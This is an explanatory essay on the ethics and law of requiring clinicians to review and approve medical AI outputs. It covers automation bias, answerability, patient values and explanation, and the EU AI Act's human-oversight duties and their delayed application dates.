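# Human-in-the-loop requirements for medical AI and the ethics of making experts comply

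## What do "human in the loop" and "compliance" mean in clinical AI?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Simple forms, such as the message that pops up when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, are decades old. Newer tools read scans, estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, and comment on a doctor's notes. As the tools have improved, regulators have mostly kept the condition that a human makes the decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them.

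When a human must accept, change or reject a machine's output before it can take effect, the arrangement is usually called "human in the loop". Medical Protection (2025), a defence body for doctors and dentists, describes outputs that a clinician supervises, validates and finally signs off.

One reason to keep a clinician in the loop is safety, since the clinician may catch the software's mistakes. That reason weakens as the software improves, but some people want a human to decide for other reasons. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, hold that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes (*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, UVA Research News, 2026). In their view, AI cannot accept a risk on a patient's behalf or take responsibility for the outcome.

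A clinician can also meet the requirement on paper by signing whatever appears on the screen. Oversight is nominal when a human signs the decision but has no real influence on it. According to the summary in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues, writing in the Lancet, think much of today's oversight is nominal and more symbolic than protective.

### What the software does in a clinic

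Thyroid ultrasound is a typical use of imaging AI. Thyroid nodules are lumps in the gland at the front of the neck. Most are harmless, but a few are cancer. The software grades a nodule's risk from the ultrasound image, and some versions also make standard suggestions about whether to take cells with a fine needle (a biopsy), when to scan again, and whether to refer the patient for surgery. The review *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* (2026) treats all of this output as auxiliary, with a licensed clinician confirming the final decision. It describes the software as particularly useful for primary care clinicians with no imaging training, but developers have tested most of the prototypes only in large referral hospitals.

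Some hospitals run risk-score models that use routine data from a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to develop sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill quickly. When the estimate crosses a threshold, an alert goes to a clinician, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. A hospital can first run the model silently, logging its estimates without showing them to anyone, to learn how well it performs on local patients and how many alerts it would produce. Its performance is harder to judge once clinicians see the alerts. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that if an alert leads a doctor to prevent the bad outcome, the model's prediction looks wrong in the data.

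Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, runs a tool called AI Consult inside its electronic patient record. While the clinician types, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically checks the notes and returns suggestions on diagnosis and treatment, with a red alert if it rates something in the notes as wrong or harmful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool in 16 clinics with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinician did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. Expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the treatment plans and notes of clinicians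 who had the tool.

With tools like these, clinicians spend less time producing a first answer and more time checking one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer and serving as the "final filter" for a flagged radiograph, a sepsis warning or a drafted message to a patient.

### In the loop, on the loop, and full automation

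"Human in the loop" comes from engineering, and writers use it loosely. The European Union's expert group on AI used it in 2019 to mean that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, according to Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. This is weaker than requiring a human's approval, because a prescription would still go through if the doctor did nothing. Medical writers tend to mean that approval is required. *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), for instance, describes qualified professionals reviewing outputs, and correcting them where necessary, before the outputs influence a patient's care.

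With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts and a person monitors it. Poursoltan and colleagues define this as a tool starting an action without prior review, with staff later checking the cases it escalated or a selection of its actions. This arrangement depends on someone noticing errors in time to correct them. Under full automation, the software carries out the task at scale and hands over only the cases that meet criteria the hospital set beforehand. People handle those cases and monitor safety, but most of the work goes through without anyone looking at it.

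One product in Utah is due to pass through all of these degrees within a single pilot. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, grades the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a plan with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions before they go out, which puts a human in the loop. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them weekly, which puts a human on the loop. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, so up to 90% may never be reviewed, which comes close to full automation. Every prescription carries a clinician's name in all three stages, although no person writes it.

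Even the strictest of these arrangements can leave the human with little to do. Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions in another Utah pilot, still had physicians reviewing the AI's output seven months after launch. Co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026) that doctors remain in the loop for now, but "the AI is still doing all the work". He meant this as a progress report, but it also describes what critics worry about.

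People disagree about whether the in-the-loop stage should be permanent. Rodman, the same physician who wants clinicians to remain accountable for treatment, argued in a 2025 talk that keeping a human in every loop erodes skills and scales badly, and that medicine should let AI do the tasks it excels at under human supervision. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported the talk. His two positions are compatible if a supervisor can be accountable for decisions she did not make individually, which is far from certain. Poursoltan and colleagues see no reason to treat automation as the natural endpoint, and think a human in the loop may remain the right arrangement permanently for many uses.

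*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a systematic review, describes a taxonomy by Singh and Szajnfarber that includes the human *under* the loop, where people use AI systems to control or influence human behaviour. A clinician who is officially in the loop could in practice be under it.

### The thyroid nodule

Toro-Tobon and colleagues open their article with an ordinary appointment. An endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that she judges to be a benign, fluid-filled cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

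If the clinician accepts the flag, the patient goes for a needle biopsy. If the nodule turns out to be a cyst, the patient didn't need it. *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public* (2026), the American Thyroid Association's digest for patients, lists stress, extra procedures and higher costs among the effects of unneeded biopsies. The clinician loses little by accepting, because few people will reproach her for ordering a test, and she will be glad she ordered it if it finds cancer.

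An override is a clinician's decision to act against the machine's recommendation, which here means not doing the biopsy. She then has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient. If she is right, the patient avoids an unnecessary procedure and she has spent some extra time, but if she is wrong, the patient's cancer goes undiagnosed for longer and she may be liable for the delay.

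A needless biopsy mainly harms the patient, whereas a mistaken override harms both patient and clinician, and even a correct override takes work that accepting the flag does not. A tired clinician therefore has a reason to accept the flag that is unrelated to the nodule. This is part of the BMJ paper's case against relying on clinicians as the failsafe.

The lopsidedness depends on which way the two readings differ. Ni and colleagues, whose study is summarised in *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public*, used images from more than 4,500 patients whose doctors had already recommended a biopsy, and asked whether software could safely reduce needless biopsies. There, accepting the software's answer means forgoing a biopsy, so the clinician who follows the software, rather than the one who overrides it, risks missing a cancer.

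### Compliance, reliance, deference and automation bias

Suppose the software flags an image as suspicious, and three endocrinologists all order a biopsy. Dr Adeyemi looks at the image again, notices an irregular edge she had missed, and changes her mind. Dr Brandt looks again and still sees a cyst, but orders the biopsy because she does not want to defend an override in court. Dr Costa stops looking when the flag appears and takes the software's answer as her own.

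All three doctors comply, because compliance means acting as the machine recommends, for whatever reason. Only Dr Costa defers, which means adopting the machine's answer because the machine gave it, in place of one's own judgement of the case. Dr Adeyemi has exercised her judgement twice. Dr Brandt has kept her own judgement but acted against it, which is a failure of some kind, though a different one from Dr Costa's. The patient's record shows the same flag, biopsy order and signature in all three cases.

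Deferring to an AI can do harm even when the human is highly skilled. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) recounts a study in which experts whose first judgement was correct abandoned it when the AI's answer differed. But deference can also be sensible. A junior doctor who has never learned to read a thyroid scan may serve the patient better by following good software than by trusting her own judgement.

Reliance is broader. A clinician relies on a tool when she leaves part of the work to it, so that the result depends on the tool doing that part well. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who says she would have sent a boy home on any other day. She says she didn't because of AI Consult, which double-checks her work. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri relied on the tool to catch what she might miss, but she did not necessarily defer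 to it, since a prompt can simply lead a clinician to go back and ask the patient a better question. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows right advice and rejects wrong advice, so judging whether it is appropriate requires finding out, case by case, which advice was right.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. For example, a doctor on a night shift might not go to the bedside of a patient who is breathing faster every hour, because the sepsis score stays low. He has relied on the software even though it made no recommendation. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities, distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which a clinician accepts the AI's conclusion when it matches her first impression and dismisses it when it doesn't. Dr Brandt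 shows no automation bias, because she gives the flag little weight as evidence about the nodule. It matters to her mainly because it could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

These distinctions matter for measurement because compliance is what hospitals can easily count. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, in the company's own small sample. That rate could come from careful doctors checking good software or from doctors approving its recommendations without checking them. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about risk scores, where close agreement between score and action may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance.

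The Kenyan trial shows that a compliance rate can leave out whether clinicians' choices were justified. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. Clinicians were free to follow all, some or none of the advice, and they followed it fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. It rated only 42 of the outputs as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so following bad advice can explain very few of those 716. Clinicians seem more often to have underused sound advice.

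That gives people who run clinics an honest motive for inducing compliance, which means choosing a design, rule or incentive to make people follow a machine's recommendations more often. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, but an earlier study in the same clinics included an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), which reports that earlier study, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to the tool, and says the results required that effort.

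The endocrinologist's hospital could lengthen the form for an override, or have the software fill in the biopsy order so that she only has to sign. More patients like hers would then have biopsies, some of which would find cancers, and every chart would still record a human decision. If a human must decide for moral or legal reasons, does the requirement still serve its purpose when the human follows the software's advice, and is it acceptable to design the system to make that happen?

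## What moral reasons are there for requiring a human decision?

Safety is no longer a reason to require a human decision if the software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a clinician checking it. Other reasons do not depend on accuracy. Someone can still believe that a person must answer for a decision to perform surgery, or that doctors owe their patients an explanation, even after learning that the software is right more often than any doctor.

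### When checking reduces errors

Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A clinician reviews every reading, correcting 60% of the wrong ones and overturning 3% of the right ones. She removes 60 errors and adds 27, which leaves 67, so her review is worth having. A newer version of the software gets only 30 scans wrong, and the clinician's rates stay the same. She now removes 18 errors and adds about 29, which leaves 41, so patients would have been better off without her review.

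If the software's error rate is *e*, and a clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers, her review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. If *c* were 20 times *s*, for example, review would do harm once the software's error rate fell below about 4.8%. This assumes that all errors are equally bad, which they aren't, and that the clinician stays as alert when errors become rare.

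It also matters whether the clinician has information that the software lacks. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe a 2018 study of retinal scans in which the software had an error rate of 5.5% and the two best specialists had rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap between software and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see the patient's history and notes, as they normally would.

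Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, consider four arguments against full automation. One is that systems learn from data supplied by fallible people, but Verdicchio and Perin concede that some systems may already be more accurate than trained professionals. They also don't put much weight on the argument that medicine needs human creativity, partly because AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that nobody expected on its way to beating the world champion in 2016. They accept the other two arguments, that attackers can tamper with a system, for instance by changing a few pixels in an image to change its classification, and that patients have a right to an explanation that an opaque system cannot provide.

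The worry about attackers is another worry about accuracy, since a secure enough system would remove it. The right to an explanation would still apply however well the AI performed. To find reasons like this, Bjerring and Busch assume that the AI is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than human practitioners, and ask what medicine would still lose by relying on it.

### Someone must be answerable

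To be answerable for a decision is to be the person whom others can rightly ask for reasons, and who can give them. The argument from answerability has three premises:

1. Somebody must be answerable for a decision that can seriously harm a patient.
2. A machine cannot be answerable.
3. If no human made the decision, nobody is answerable for it.

Few people dispute the first premise, and Verdicchio and Perin defend the second. They hold that a responsible agent has a normal capacity to deliberate and is aware that the decision is her own. They don't require free will in the sense of an uncaused will, because they think we can hold people responsible partly because outside influences, such as rules and the threat of sanctions, shape what people do. Software lacks this awareness, so nobody would regard a harmful error as the software's own fault, and punishing it would communicate nothing.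 A hospital can suspend, reprogram or scrap a dangerous system, but only to prevent more harm.

The third premise comes from the literature on responsibility gaps. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn their behaviour from data. The makers and operators of such a machine cannot fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for its actions, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, asking who could be to blame for a war crime if neither the programmer nor the commander chose it. Requiring a doctor to make the decision seems to close the gap in medicine.

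This premise is the weakest of the three. Whoever at the hospital chose the software, tested it and kept it running can answer for doing so, just as the head of a laboratory answers for a blood analyser although no one second-guesses each result. If that is enough, someone must be in charge of the system, but a clinician need not decide each case. A doctor who is required to make the decision may also be just a convenient person to blame. If she had no way of telling that an output was wrong, blaming her is no fairer than blaming the programmer. Mishra, in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, denies that accountable use of AI requires anyone to know the model's reasoning.

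A defender can reply that answering for a system is different from answering for what happened to a particular patient. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a 2024 article in the American Journal of Bioethics, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. A person is answerable if we can address her as someone who responds to reasons, and accountable if she is an appropriate target for sanctions when things go wrong. A hospital director may well be accountable for the thyroid software. But if a patient asks why her doctor treated a harmless cyst as a likely cancer, the director can only cite the software's track record, and a better answer has to come from someone who examined her.

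The reply works only if someone did examine her. Verdicchio and Perin use what they call the principle of confidence to try to say how much examining is enough. Under this principle, a driver may assume that other drivers are taking due care until there are concrete signs that one of them isn't. A doctor may likewise rely on an AI system, but she has a duty to contradict it when she has serious, concrete doubts about its output. They acknowledge that a doctor may not notice any sign of error unless she checks the output.

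How answerable a physician must be to the patient seems to depend on the stakes. If an app prescribes the wrong acne cream, it may be enough that a named physician investigates complaints and can change the app. That would be far too little for the removal of a breast. Who should pay compensation is a separate question, because the law can make a company pay even when nobody is to blame.

### Treatment choices contain value judgements

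Rosalind McDougall made the best-known version of this argument in *Computer knows best?* (2019). She worried that systems such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, could contain fixed and covert value judgements.

Suppose one treatment offers a patient a better chance of living five years, and another offers fewer years with less pain and less time in hospital. Data can show how likely each outcome is, but not which one she should prefer. Any program that ranks one treatment first has also ranked the outcomes somehow. If its designers chose survival as the goal, the patient receives their preference as a medical finding. Medicine spent decades moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best, and McDougall fears that the same paternalism will return with a computer in the doctor's place. She wants systems to be "value-flexible", meaning responsive to the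 individual patient's goals.

Diagnostic tools contain value judgements too. Before software can flag a thyroid nodule as suspicious, someone has to decide how many needless biopsies are acceptable for each cancer found. Patients might set that number differently depending on whether they fear a missed cancer or needles more.

Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused giving advice with making a decision. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes 2021) later revisited their exchange. Bjerring and Busch take a view similar to Di Nucci's, although they are critics of opaque AI. If a system is designed to eradicate a disease and its recommendation clashes with what the patient cares about, she and her doctor can discuss it and look for another treatment. They therefore see no obvious conflict between relying on such systems and respecting patients' values.

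That is right as long as the doctor and patient can see that there is something to discuss. If the program prints a ranking without stating the goal it used, a patient who would give up some months of life for milder side effects has no cue to say so. The doctor may also miss the issue, particularly if she shares the designers' priorities.

A more serious problem with using this argument to defend the clinician's role is that it doesn't mention clinicians. If the value judgement belongs to the patient, then the patient is the human who has to decide. A value-flexible program could ask her what she hopes for and fears, perhaps at greater length than a busy oncologist would. The usual reply is that many people arrive without settled preferences and work them out by talking to someone. McDougall herself suggests that well-designed systems could prompt doctors and patients to discuss the goals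 of treatment. But, as Bjerring and Busch note, patients differ in how much they want to take part in such decisions. Some might also find a program easier to talk to.

So the argument strongly supports the patient's right to decide, but supports the clinician's presence less strongly. Making the program more accurate does not weaken the argument, because perfect predictions of every outcome would still not settle which outcome is worth having. Even if a program could predict the patient's choice perfectly, she would still have to make it.

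### Patients are owed reasons and a relationship of trust

Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A deep learning network, a kind of AI that learns patterns from data, was trained on the records of millions of patients and predicts an aggressive type of breast cancer better than any human expert. Nobody knows why the patterns it found are associated with the disease. The network puts Mary's risk at 92%. Her doctor accepts the estimate because it comes from the best available source, and tells Mary.

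Mary asks why her risk is so high. Her doctor can say that the network is very reliable, but not which facts about Mary led to the number. In a second version of the case, the network ranks treatments. It puts removing both breasts first and gives a low chance of success to the hormonal treatment, which Mary would much prefer. Her doctor can explain the side effects of each, but not why one should work so much better than the other. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed decision, because she doesn't understand the reason for giving up the treatment she prefers.

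The main objection is that ordinary medicine leaves Mary in the same position. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors routinely make decisions they can't fully explain, because so much about disease and treatment remains unknown. People accept that a patient can consent to an effective drug before anyone knows how it works.

Bjerring and Busch distinguish the network in two ways from tests and drugs that doctors can't explain. When a doctor can't explain a blood test, some specialist usually can, whereas nobody can explain the network. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, a doctor can tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. The network's estimate, however, might rest on a combination of education, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would mean nothing to anyone.

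The answer about drugs is less convincing than it looks. A hospital that has tested the network properly can give Mary the same kind of facts, such as how many women like her were in the test group and how often the network was right about them. It can't explain her own case, but a doctor prescribing a poorly understood drug often can't do that either. The argument also applies to any opaque decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, so it counts against an experienced doctor acting on a hunch but not against a transparent program that could give Mary its reasons.

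Scholars disagree about how much explanation a patient needs. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* suggests that a patient may only need to know that a system looks for patterns in data, that experts classified the data first, and that designers weighted certain features to avoid missed cases or false alarms. Bjerring and Busch doubt that such an abstract account would be even minimally informative to most people. Public opinion seems at first to weaken the case for explanation. In citizens' juries, where members of the public heard evidence and deliberated, participants cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other fields when they had to weigh them against accuracy. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* responds that this finding assumes "explanation" means the same thing in every context, when a patient may want something quite different from a technical account.

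The article proposes giving the patient a larger role. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who takes from Kant the idea that people who reason together are "fellow workers". They make claims that the others can contest, and they try to see the point of what the others contribute. A patient would therefore contribute questions as well as preferences. To answer the questions, the doctor has to find reasons for relying on the software, which may lead the doctor to check whether she has any. The article suggests that this could counter automation bias. Making clinicians more accountable and informing them about the bias have had little success. The idea is a reasonable guess for now, because the article presents no trial of it.

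Patients also have information that the software lacks. Some programs estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids, and a high score can lead a doctor to disbelieve a patient who says she is in pain and refuse her a painkiller. A doctor who treats the patient as a fellow worker has to consider her account as evidence alongside the score.

One objection is that co-reasoning expects too much of people who are frightened, confused or very ill. The article's response is that co-reasoning has to fit in with other concerns such as efficiency, and that patients who take part don't become liable for the result. The article is deliberately vague, as it states, about what clinics should do. It is hard to see how co-reasoning could work for an unconscious patient unless a relative takes part.

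Trust is a related reason to require a human decision. Joshua Hatherley argued in 2020 that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and that trust between patients and clinicians could weaken as patients come to depend on software. A patient who trusts her doctor expects the doctor to care what happens to her, and software doesn't care. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, had already asked what care looks like when a clinician deals with data as much as with people. A sceptic can answer that patients mainly need medicine to be reliable, and that some have good grounds for not trusting their doctors. This objection shows that a doctor's presence doesn't guarantee trust, but not that trust is worthless.

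### Three conditions for a physician's decision

Doctors might claim a right to decide simply because they are doctors. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), a paper from the University of Tübingen in Frontiers in Medicine, rejects that claim. A patient may refuse treatment for bad reasons or for none, because it's her life. A physician has no such freedom over the patient's treatment. Her professional autonomy is a means of promoting the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's wishes, and if something else serves those ends better, limiting her autonomy can be justified. (The paper sets aside conscientious objection, for instance to abortion, which it expects AI to leave untouched.)

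The paper nevertheless holds that physicians still need autonomy, given the limitations of current tools, and it sets three conditions for exercising it.

The first is **information**. The physician must know enough about the tool and its output to judge whether a recommendation suits the patient. She doesn't need to know how the software reached it, since doctors often act on good evidence that a treatment works without knowing why. But some understanding helps her spot exceptions. An endocrinologist who knows that a thyroid tool was trained mostly on data from patients at large referral hospitals can be more cautious about using it in a village clinic. Someone else has to evaluate the tool before it reaches her, because she doesn't have time to audit the training data herself.

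**Competence** is the ability to use that information. The physician should know the tool's error rates, the task it was built for and how much a poor image affects the result. She should also monitor how using the tool affects her own skills. When the software and a clinical guideline disagree, she has to weigh one against the other and explain the disagreement to the patient. The paper warns that a person who rejects an AI recommendation often needs more and better evidence than the recommendation was based on.

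The third condition is **voluntariness**, which means the physician can depart from the recommendation when she has good grounds. As of 2024, the paper reported no known proposals to oblige physicians to follow AI. Its greater concern was with fear of the courts, which could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands", and with staff shortages and payment rules that leave no room for a proper review. If the endocrinologist's hospital makes the override form longer, she is less free to depart from the recommendation, even though she is as well informed and competent as before.

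A hospital can therefore require a physician's review while making that review impossible. The paper says nobody should design or introduce AI support in this way. Its conditions describe what a physician needs in order to decide, but they don't prove that a physician must make the decision. Since the paper justifies physicians' autonomy by its benefit to patients, evidence that patients did better without that autonomy would be a reason to limit it.

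### The "lethal prejudice" and the reply

London argues that because medical knowledge has so many gaps, careful testing deserves more confidence than a good explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium, in use for half a century, steadies patients' moods. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer spreads suggested that it was safer to remove as much tissue as possible. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

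London also argues that if a hospital chooses the less accurate of two models because its staff can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of other benefits that make up for this harm.

His argument, usually read as an objection to demands for explainable AI, also applies to requirements for a human decision. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes a passage in which he includes a preference for less accurate "human decision-makers". In the example of the 1,000 scans, the improved software made 30 errors alone and 41 with a clinician checking it. Anyone who still wants the clinician there has to explain how the patients affected by the 11 extra errors are compensated by some other benefit.

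Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems outright. But they deny that it settles which systems to prefer, and offer three opposing considerations.

The most important reason is that an accurate output helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. Clinicians misread probabilities and see patterns in noise. They also sometimes reject good advice from an algorithm even after watching it perform well, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. It is most common when people are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore help patients more than a better one they ignore or misuse.

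Clinicians may also want help other than a verdict. In one study, some pathologists wanted the software only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then judge themselves. It mattered less to them whether the software was always right. Hatherley and colleagues add that even if a preference for understandable tools is a prejudice, designers have reason to accommodate it, because a tool has no benefit if nobody uses it.

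Finally, the sacrifice may not be necessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that simpler models can often match opaque ones, especially on the well-structured data common in medicine. Mishra doubts that this will last. An interpretable model relies heavily on what people already understand about a disease, and he thinks this understanding is unlikely to grow as fast as data and computing power.

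In 2022, Hatherley and colleagues could point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems improved patients' health. Large trials have taken place since then. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult partly supports their argument, because better-rated treatment plans did not clearly lead to fewer treatment failures.

Their reply is a good answer to anyone who would choose a tool by its test scores alone, but it is less useful for defending a human decision. They say accurate software can fail to improve outcomes largely because clinicians ignore or misinterpret it. Someone who fully agreed could conclude that the hospital should remove the clinician from the decision. They also appeal to patients' health, just as London does, so a trial that showed better health without the clinician would defeat their argument.

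The reasons that don't depend on accuracy hold up better against London's argument, but not all equally well. London allows that other benefits can offset a loss of accuracy, and a patient would count it as a benefit to be treated according to her own goals rather than given the best treatment for a goal she doesn't share. Answerability is a weaker reason if the people who run the system can answer for it without adding errors. The case for explanations depends on whether patients would accept more mistakes in exchange for them, and the citizens' juries suggest that many wouldn't.

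*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* rejects the idea of trading accuracy against explanation. Following O'Neill, it holds that the two can't be weighed on a common scale, and that good judgement tries to satisfy several principles at once. For example, obtaining a patient's consent perfectly doesn't make up for treating her badly. The article concedes that some trade-offs remain, and favours settling them through institutional bodies that include patients, staff and managers. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* also avoids a general rule, counting explainability as one consideration without giving it automatic priority. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

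### What the human has to do

A clinician's signature does not by itself serve any of these reasons. Each calls for different work, so a clinic that designs its reviews to catch errors may do nothing to ensure that decisions reflect a patient's values. This leaves open whether a clinician who defers to the software can still do that work.

| Reason for requiring a human | What the human must actually do | If the machine is more accurate alone |
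|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Correct more wrong outputs than she spoils right ones | The reason lapses |
| Answerability | Examine the case closely enough to give her own reasons for the decision, and contradict the output when she has concrete grounds for doubt | It holds, though for minor decisions the people who run the system may be able to answer instead |
| The patient's values | Find out what the patient wants from treatment, tell her which goal the recommendation serves, and let her choose differently | It holds, but the person who must decide is the patient |
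| Reasons for the patient | Explain why the recommendation suits this patient, answer her questions, and treat what she reports as evidence | It holds unless the software can explain itself to her |
| Trust | Put the patient's interests first and be honest about how far she relied on the software | It holds if patients can rely on software but cannot trust it |

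## What does the law require of the human?

Dr Costa, the endocrinologist who stops looking at a thyroid image as soon as the software flags it, now has 200 scans a day to review. She has approved every output, each within about four seconds. She is licensed and trained, and the button for rejecting an output works.

Whether this is lawful depends on where she works. Some rules require only that a qualified person is present and has the authority to override the software. Others require that she can review the basis of a recommendation, or that she actually reviews it, and a few depend on whether she has any real influence on the outcome. Most of these rules bind software companies, hospitals or insurers rather than Dr Costa. A patient she harmed might also sue for negligence, whatever these rules require.

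### The EU AI Act requires someone who could intervene

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. (IVDs are tests on samples such as blood.) The device rules require this assessment for the vast majority of diagnostic and decision-support software.

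Article 14 deals with human oversight and binds the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system and sells it. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
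- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

The overseer must be *able* to do all of these things. A company can meet Article 14 by selling software that a competent doctor could question and overrule, even if the doctor who uses it never does.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act doesn't require a person to verify each output of a cancer detector, although lawmakers could have written a similar rule for that.

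Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Under Article 14(4)(b), providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when a system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions. A provider can do this with training material or an on-screen warning, but it doesn't control how many scans a hospital gives each doctor. Awareness may not help much, since telling clinicians about the bias has had little success so far.

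The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties as a "deployer", an organisation or professional that uses a system under its own authority. A doctor with her own practice can also be a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

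For an overworked clinician, the most useful word in Article 26 is "support". A hospital that expects a doctor to check 200 scans but gives her only enough time to glance at them has arguably not supported her. But Article 26 also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, and no court has yet had to decide how much time an overseer needs.

It is also unclear how an inspector would tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias and understand a system's limits well enough. Testing for these things will also be difficult. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human Oversight Guideline* on Article 14, but the Europe-wide technical standards are late.

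Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the hospital guide *The EU AI Act*. The guide cites a study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

Article 5 of the Act limits how AI systems may induce compliance. It bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The guide gives the example of a system that uses hidden persuasive cues to affect whether patients take their medicine or which treatment they choose. The ban isn't limited to patients, so it could also protect a doctor whom software manipulates into a harmful decision. It probably doesn't cover a biopsy order that the software has already filled in, because the doctor can see what the software has done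 and change it.

### The oversight duties do not apply to medical devices yet

The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Articles 14 and 26 have not taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The new date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, is 2 December 2027. The official reason is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *The EU AI Act*, published in June, still gives August 2026 as the date hospitals should prepare for.

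Some software may be exempt from these duties for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers hospitals that use the system. But for systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore use a thyroid tool from 2027 for years without any duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer.

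The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This makes it easier for a hospital to comply by offering a course, whether or not its doctors learn to spot a bad output.
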